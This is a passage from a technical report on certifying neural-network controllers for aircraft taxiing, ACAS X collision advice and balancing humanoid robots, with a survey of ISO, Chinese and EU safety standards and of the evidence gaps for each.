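Daedalean's report does not cover taxiing, and no authority appears to have published a list of requirements for taxiing. The table applies the W-shaped process to an aircraft that must stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. The last column lists what appears to be missing from published work.

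| Item | What the applicant has to state or show | Closest evidence | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Runways, markings and crossings; height and direction of the sun; cloud, rain and visibility; water, snow, rubber and worn paint; speed; starting position and angle | Simulations that link failures to dim light, shadows and a runway crossing | Confirmation of these limits at a real airport |
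| Data coverage | Labelled images for each combination of conditions | Simulated images, mostly of one runway | A coverage analysis of real taxi images |
| Performance | Limits on the network's errors, and proof that they keep the aircraft within 1.5 m | 86% of simulated runs passed with the best retrained TaxiNet | A failure rate from a real aircraft |
| Robustness | Limits on the effect of noise, dirt and small changes to the image | Attacks on a small TaxiNet, and proofs about it | Proofs for a full-size network |
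| Target hardware | The same accuracy, fast enough, on the aircraft's own computer | None | All of it |
| Monitor | The share of real failures it catches, and its false alarm rate | Simulated tests of shields and filters; a geometric check for landing | A detection rate for real failures |
| Fallback | A stop within the space left after the alarm | Certified brakes; one live exercise in which an aircraft stopped when its camera failed | The risk to other traffic from a stopped aircraft |
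| Later changes | New evidence after each retraining | Experiments in which one repair caused new failures | An agreed rule for what to repeat |

The performance item is the easiest to turn into a requirement on the network. With the usual steering rule, a constant error in the cross-track estimate moves the aircraft by the same amount, and each degree of constant error in the heading estimate moves it another 0.6 m. An engineer could therefore allow the network biases of 0.5 m and 1°. Together these put the aircraft 1.1 m off the line, which leaves 0.4 m for crosswind, tyre slip and brief errors.

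Testers can check these two limits on recorded images, without letting the network steer, but they have to check each set of conditions separately. A network that estimates the aircraft's position 1.5 m too far right every sunny morning and 1.5 m too far left every sunny afternoon has an average error of zero, yet it steers the aircraft to Boeing's limit both times. Testers still have to test the closed loop, because the limits on bias don't cover errors that change during a run.

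Data coverage takes more work. Five ranges of cross-track error, three of heading error, six of sun height, eight of sun direction, four kinds of weather and three pavement conditions give 8,640 combinations for a single runway. Some of these never occur at a given airport, but the rest need images. Katz and colleagues' 10,000 training images would provide about one per combination if spread evenly, but they all show the same 200 m of runway.

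Real images of large deviations are easier to collect for taxiing than for landing. Photographing a dangerous approach requires flying one, but a crew can safely drive a slow aircraft 8 m off the centreline of a closed runway, at any angle. These are the positions where the network's accuracy matters most. The crew still has to wait for the right weather and a low sun, which could take most of a year at each airport.

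The evidence is weakest in the rows for the target hardware and the monitor. Hardware tests are routine once a product exists, so their absence mostly reflects the early stage of the work. The lack of a detection rate for the monitor is more serious, because the safety of the whole design depends on that rate.

### Inputs that engineers can check one by one

For some learned systems, engineers can check every input. Christensen and colleagues study neural networks for ACAS X, a new generation of systems that warn pilots of a possible collision. A large table already lists the correct advice, such as to turn or climb, for each combination of distance, direction, speed and a few other quantities. Even a reduced version of one such table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, whereas a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A network can approximate the table in far less space, but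 it gets some entries wrong, and wrong advice could steer an aircraft towards the other one.

A Safety Net removes these errors. Engineers run the trained network on every entry in the table, compare its output with the stored value, and save the entries it gets wrong in a second, smaller table. In flight, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if that table has no matching entry. If the full table had a million entries and the network got 97% of them right, the smaller table would hold 30,000.

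Christensen and colleagues tested this on two simplified, open-source versions of the system. Their best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units each and matched at least 97% of the table's entries. Together, the network and its corrections were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice. The combined system gives the right answer for every entry however poor the network is, because a worse network only needs a bigger correction table.

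The guarantee covers only the points in the table, whereas a real aircraft is usually somewhere between two points. An earlier version of the method used a verifier to cover the regions in between, but only for a small part of the problem, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. The full tables can also be up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in this study. A "right" answer is one that agrees with the table, so someone has to show separately that the table itself is safe.

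None of this works for camera images. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, even the small TaxiNet's 128 pixels allow about 10³⁰⁸ different images. There is also no table of correct answers to compare the network's outputs with, so a faster computer wouldn't help.

Engineers could not rely on a correction table for positions instead, because the aircraft needs TaxiNet to find out where it is. The taxiing proofs divide the runway into 16,384 cells, and engineers could list the cells in which TaxiNet steers badly, but the aircraft would have to know which cell it was in to look up the correction.

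### Process and monitors, or stronger guarantees

Authorities have to decide whether a careful process and a good monitor are enough to approve a camera-based controller, or whether to wait for stronger guarantees about the network.

Neophytides's guidelines, which a researcher at Boeing's Spanish branch co-wrote, recommend the gradual route, with early talks with regulators, step-by-step deployment, monitoring during operation and a conventional fallback. A supporter of this approach can point out that DO-178C makes software mistakes less likely and easier to find without proving that there are none, and that the W-shaped process aims to do the same for machine learning. Waiting also does harm if the system would have prevented accidents. According to figures cited by Balduzzi and colleagues, 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing, and a camera that works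 when GPS fails might prevent some of them.

Christensen and colleagues take the stricter view that statistical tests alone can't meet EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests covers every input, and that the design itself should rule out wrong outputs. The comparison with DO-178C is also less favourable than it looks, because a reviewer who finds a mistake in ordinary code can read the surrounding lines, understand the cause and correct it, whereas a developer can usually only retrain a network and test everything again.

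Clavière and colleagues also doubt that the usual process can work for networks. They want a proof about the whole system instead, which would allow the network to make errors as long as none leads to an accident. This suits taxiing well because the steering can recover from a short error. Even with such a proof, an authority would still have to decide whether a generator's images accurately represent a real runway in the rain.

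The dispute is therefore largely about the monitor. In Balduzzi and colleagues' analysis of a landing without a pilot, a working monitor turns a catastrophic error into a minor one, but losing the monitor is itself catastrophic, so its software would need level A. A monitor can meet that level because it can be conventional code. However, level A shows only that the monitor does what its designers specified, so it can still miss a low sun if nobody specified a test that detects it.

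This matters more when the failure is more severe. In the earlier example of a network that fails once in 100 hours, about 3,000 realistic test faults were enough for a "major" failure. For a "hazardous" failure, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the monitor and fallback may miss only one in 100,000 of the network's failures, and demonstrating that takes 300,000 test faults without a miss. Engineers can generate that many in a simulator, but they would struggle to show that so many simulated faults resemble real ones.

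Process evidence and a monitor therefore look sufficient for slow taxiing on a clear runway, once someone has measured the monitor's detection rate on real images, but not yet for operation near people or at high speed. In those conditions, a second monitor that uses a different sensor would help more than a better proof about the network. If the two monitors miss faults independently, each can miss at most about one fault in 300, and fewer than 1,000 test faults per monitor could show that it meets this limit. GPS is the obvious choice for the second sensor. But Boeing wanted a camera partly to cover GPS failures, and during those failures the aircraft would have to stop or hand over to a pilot.

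## What safety standards require of humanoids

A humanoid's maker can usually sell it without the approval from an authority that an aircraft needs before it enters service. The maker first assesses the robot's risks and checks it against standards, many of them voluntary. Nearly all of these standards are written on the assumption that a machine stays in place when its power is off.

A robot arm on a factory floor fits that assumption. If a person comes too close, the safety system cuts the power, brakes hold the joints, and the arm stays where it is. Engineers call this immediate power cut a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the machine keeps its power until it has come to rest. *Beyond the Collision*, a Machine Design article by the technology chief of a robot safety company, points out that for a walking humanoid, a category 0 stop could be more dangerous than the hazard that triggered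 it. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of an IEEE study group, warns that a humanoid may topple even with every joint locked.

In 2025, standards experts proposed a new standard for balancing robots. Their proposal, which the British trade association MTA circulated for comment, explains why the first three standards in the table don't cover these machines. The other rows are based on Prather and Keller and on an ISO working draft.

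| Standard | Machines it covers | Why a balancing humanoid doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Leaves out the risks of moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes robots that balance actively |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Leaves out industrial workplaces |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Robot arms that work with people | Assumes a fixed or stable base |
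| ANSI/RIA R15.08-1 | Industrial mobile robots (US) | Allows legs, but considers tipping only from heavy or far-reaching loads |
| ISO 26058-1 (draft) | Industrial mobile robots | Excludes robots that balance actively |

ISO 13482 doesn't fully cover a humanoid in a home. It requires makers to minimise overturning and falling, but for the details it refers to stability standards for wheelchairs, and a wheelchair can't recover its balance by taking a step. Prather and Keller conclude that the maker bears the whole burden of proving a humanoid safe.

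### The first standard for balancing robots

The proposal became ISO 25785-1, a draft standard for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO uses this term for robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. The definition includes four-legged robots and two-wheeled balancers because it doesn't depend on the number of legs.

The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, such as warehouses, and so does not cover the public areas of shops, streets or homes. It also excludes robots that people ride or wear, freezer work, explosive surroundings, and dangerous loads such as molten metal. Robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, for example by remote control, are excluded too. A humanoid that an operator steers from another room would therefore be outside the standard, even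 if a neural network keeps it upright and it could fall on people nearby.

Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule. In June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft under consultation, and it does not appear to have advanced since. It still needs a wider vote and final approval, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. A second part, on installing these robots for particular jobs, will be a separate project.

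Novanta adds that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them, which would allow learned controllers. But a requirement such as "the robot must not fall on anyone" is useful only if an assessor can check it, and there is no agreed way to do that for balance.

### Why reliability ratings fit balance badly

ISO 10218 requires the most important safety functions of industrial robots to meet performance level d, which allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Makers can instead meet SIL 2, a level on a related scale, with a hardware fault tolerance of 1, which means that a single hardware fault must not disable the function.

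These ratings work well for a function such as cutting the power when someone opens a gate, because it relies on a few parts with known failure rates that engineers can combine. Balance needs sensors, a model of the robot, planning and control to work together, and it also depends on the floor and on what the robot is doing. Prather and Keller therefore argue that success rates in particular situations describe balance better than failures per hour.

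A robot that takes one step a second takes 3,600 steps an hour. If every fall counted as a dangerous failure, level d would allow about one fall in 3.6 billion steps. That figure would be useful only with a description of the floor, because a robot that meets it on dry concrete might fall within minutes on a wet ramp.

A humanoid could fall on a wet ramp even if every part worked as designed. Automated driving has the same problem, since a camera in perfect order can still miss a pedestrian. Car engineers use a separate standard, ISO 21448, to look for hazards that arise without a malfunction, and the study group recommends a similar analysis for humanoids.

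Most safety standards also require that a stop introduce no new hazards, but a humanoid may have to swing its arms or take a step to stop without falling. Either movement could hit someone, so under a strict reading the standards would forbid the movements that prevent a fall.

In 2025, Prather and Keller found no published standard tests for humanoid balance and outlined six. Testers would push a standing robot, send it over slopes and uneven ground, load it with different weights, have it handle objects, make it fall, and have it hand things to a person. They would record results such as the largest push it withstood, how often it fell with a load, and the impact forces. Prather and Keller proposed no pass marks, because the acceptable values depend on where the robot will work.

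The study group acknowledges that there are too many combinations of task, floor and disturbance to test them all, and that nobody has proved that good test results carry over to real work. Shi and colleagues' four-legged robot passed the standard push tests but fell every time an adversary chose the pushes. If a test standard fixes its pushes in advance, makers could train a network to pass it without making the robot much safer.

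The report therefore calls for a second kind of evidence, that the controller itself guarantees safe behaviour, for example by checking that each planned step leaves the robot able to recover. It lists the capture point as one possible measure, but the capture point describes the robot only at one instant, so a standard would also have to specify how far ahead the controller must predict.

### New performance standards

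China has moved faster than ISO, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements, and the sixth specifies a shared simulation platform so that test results from different makers are comparable. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) discusses the standards in an interview with E Lei, who heads standards at the organisation that led the drafting of the motion control part.

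| Motion control item | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Updates of the body's state | At least 200 per second | Required |
| Time to compute a whole-body movement | At most 20 ms | Required |
| Control cycle at each joint | At most 1 ms | Recommended |
| Top walking speed on flat ground, unloaded | At least 1 m/s | Minimum ability |
| Speed near people | At most 0.5 m/s | Suggested |

A learned policy that issues 50 commands a second, like most of those in this report, has exactly 20 ms for each one. The joint rule in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* runs at 500 Hz, or once every 2 ms, so it would not meet the recommendation. These figures rule out controllers that are too slow to balance well, but they don't measure how often a robot falls. E Lei describes the values as minimums and says that a humanoid can hardly move below 200 updates a second.

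The speed near people is the figure most directly related to safety. Beijing Daily calls it a red line but also describes it as a suggested maximum. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), a draft government plan aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including some on safety governance.

In September 2026, Jin (2026) reported in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* that Chinese specialists had published the world's first international standard for evaluating legged robots, with tests on stairs, slopes and obstacles. ISO issued the standard, ISO 18646-5, in July. The German standards body's entry for it lists the service robot performance group in ISO's robotics committee as responsible (ISO, 2026). The standard covers how well a legged robot moves, and the catalogue entry says its scope excludes verifying or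 validating safety requirements (ISO, 2026). A maker can therefore cite a good result on stairs as evidence of the robot's ability, but not as proof that it is safe on stairs with people below it.

### European law on learned safety functions

Most of these standards are voluntary, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, is binding. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to a guide by Pilz (2023), a maker of safety equipment. Makers of six categories of product must use an outside assessor instead of declaring compliance themselves. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*.

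The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", as Cristal Standards (2025) points out, so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before the robot is sold. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* interprets the term broadly, so that a pre-trained model may count if it adapts its behaviour during operation. But responding differently to each push shouldn't be enough to make a balance policy self-evolving, since a thermostat also responds differently to each temperature and isn't considered self-evolving.

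Wording elsewhere in the Regulation favours a narrower reading. A passage that IBF Solutions quotes requires makers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of such behaviour over the machine's life. A frozen network has no intended evolution, although its maker may replace it with a new version. An official guide could settle the question, but its editors were still drafting it in April 2026, according to *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from the EU's machinery expert group.

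*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also changes which EU law will contain the detailed requirements, by amending both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now appear only in the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission has to write them, as KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects them by 2 August 2028 (*The EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Having the requirements in one law saves makers from two separate assessments, but the trade union federation industriAll Europe objects that machinery is losing the AI Act's strongest protections.

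For about a year and a half, an assessor may have to judge a learned safety function without those requirements or a finished ISO 25785-1. A maker can avoid that assessment by keeping the network out of the safety function.

### Whether learned balance is a safety function

Agility Robotics' Digit is the best-documented attempt to do this. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes how the design developed. An early version had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell when communication failed, which created a new danger. The next design put a safety controller inside the robot, where it can step in if the main control system makes a bad decision. It also gave Digit a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep power until Digit can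 stop without falling, and the safety controller's functions meet performance level d.

The safety controller is conventional, so existing methods can rate it. But a controller also has to keep Digit upright between the alarm and the power cutoff. NVIDIA, whose software Agility uses for training, says Digit's whole-body controller was trained over millions of simulated reinforcement-learning episodes. If that controller also balances the robot during the stop, the rated safety controller only sends the stop command, and an unrated neural network carries it out. In its account, Agility doesn't specify which controller balances the robot during the stop.

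A chain of this kind is no more reliable than its least reliable part. Suppose a robot has to stop for a person once an hour, and its network fails to keep it upright in one stop out of 1,000. The stopping function then fails once in 1,000 hours on average, which is 1,000 times the level d limit, even if the safety controller never fails. Meeting level d would require the network to fail in at most one stop in a million.

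A maker could test this. By the 3/n rule, three million stops without a fall would be enough, and 100 robots each stopping once a minute, day and night, would complete them in three weeks. Choosing the stops is harder, because they would have to represent the floors, loads, postures and pushes of real work, and no standard defines that mixture. The maker would also have to repeat the test after every significant change to the network.

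The maker's best argument against safety-rating the balance controller is that balancing is part of the robot's ordinary work, like the swing of an industrial arm. Although an arm can move dangerously, engineers rate the fence or sensor that keeps people away from it, not the software that plans its movements. This argument is sound for a robot behind barriers, as Digit has been so far, because a fall there hurts nobody.

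Without barriers, a humanoid's balance controller is outside the safety function only while people stay out of the robot's reach. Once someone is close enough for the robot to fall on, a loss of balance immediately raises the risk of injury, and a safety function is defined as one whose failure has that effect. Prather and Keller likewise place balance-related actions within the safety system. The same network can therefore become part of the safety function when a worker walks into an empty aisle.

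Several groups are working on ways to rate such a network. NVIDIA describes ISO/IEC TS 22440 as an emerging standard for functional safety and AI. Agility Robotics, which contributes to the standard, wants makers to measure how often a model fails, identify the causes, and keep checking its performance after delivery. These checks would document the network's performance, but somebody still has to decide what failure rate is low enough, and under which conditions.

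### Ways round the problem, and their costs

With enough distance, makers can keep balance out of the safety function. In the earlier example, a robot 1.7 m tall had to detect a person 5.5 m away in order to sit down before they came within reach. That calculation relied on the network to sit down properly. Suppose the safety controller instead cuts the power if the robot isn't seated on time, and allow one more second for it to collapse. The distance becomes

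1.7 + 1.5 × (0.5 + 2 + 1) = 6.95 m.

If the person is at least about 7 m away, the robot will be on the ground before they reach it, whether it sits down or falls. Their safety then doesn't depend on the network's reliability, provided the robot stays where it is. If a faulty network could walk the robot towards the person at 1 m/s in the meantime, the distance needed would increase to about 10.5 m.

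A clear circle with a radius of 7 m covers about 150 m², and few warehouse aisles have that much open space. Keeping a distance also fails when a person steps out from behind a shelf, and it takes away much of a humanoid's purpose. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) that a humanoid's core value is to touch things, which is hard to combine with a safety principle of never touching anything.

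The scheme also depends on detecting people reliably. Agility plans to run detection for Digit 5 on an NVIDIA computing platform, and its discussion of AI safety suggests that the detection is at least partly learned. If so, the network that needs a safety rating is the one for detection instead of the one for balance. That is some progress, because testers can check detection on recorded images, which they can't do for balance.

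Prather and Keller suggest having the robot stand so that it would fall away from the person if the power failed, which would allow a smaller zone. This doesn't work when there are people on both sides. Leaning away also reduces how hard a push the robot can withstand in that direction.

Speed limits make stopping easier. In the earlier pendulum example, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s needs one more step to stop, but below about 0.4 m/s it needs none. A limit of 0.5 m/s instead of 1 m/s also reduces the 10.5 m distance to about 8.7 m, if the safety controller can enforce the limit independently of the network.

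The speed limit doubles the time the robot takes for every trip near people. It makes collisions much safer but does little to make a fall less dangerous. At 0.5 m/s, a 64.5 kg robot has about 8 joules of kinetic energy, compared with about 500 joules from a fall.

A lighter, shorter robot releases less energy when it falls. A 35 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by half a metre releases about 170 joules, a third as much. But a smaller robot can usually carry less, and any load that falls with it adds to the energy released. The 50 pounds that Digit 5 can lift would release more than 200 joules falling 1 m.

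Nobody yet knows how light a humanoid must be to be safe. ISO/TS 15066 limits the force of contact between people and robot arms, but only for planned work in a shared space. Prather and Keller describe the corresponding limits for humanoids as completely unknown. They suggest soft contact points, a low centre of gravity and airbags as further protection, but showing that these measures are sufficient would require the same limits.

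The remaining option is to use the network while the robot walks and works, then switch to a conventional balance controller to stop it. Engineers can analyse a simple rule for standing, and the earlier proof for the pendulum model establishes which pushes that rule can withstand. The rule also doesn't change when the maker retrains the network.

If the alarm comes when one foot is in the air or the capture point is already past the toes, the robot has to step before a standing rule can work. A conventional stepping controller could do this, but it would be far more complex than the standing rule. Prather and Keller also count advanced conventional methods, along with learned policies, among the algorithms that make risk hard to judge. The simpler solution is to keep the robot below 0.4 m/s near people and add a monitor that triggers the stop while the standing rule can still succeed. The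 robot would then be slower and stop more often than it would with the network alone.

A humanoid might not get the safety rating even with a perfect conventional controller, because its leg hardware could still fail. Under the SIL 2 option in ISO 10218, a single hardware fault must not disable the safety function. Most humanoids have only one motor at each joint, and a standing robot will probably fall if an ankle or knee motor fails. Adding a second motor at each leg joint could meet the requirement, but it would make the robot heavier and any fall more dangerous.
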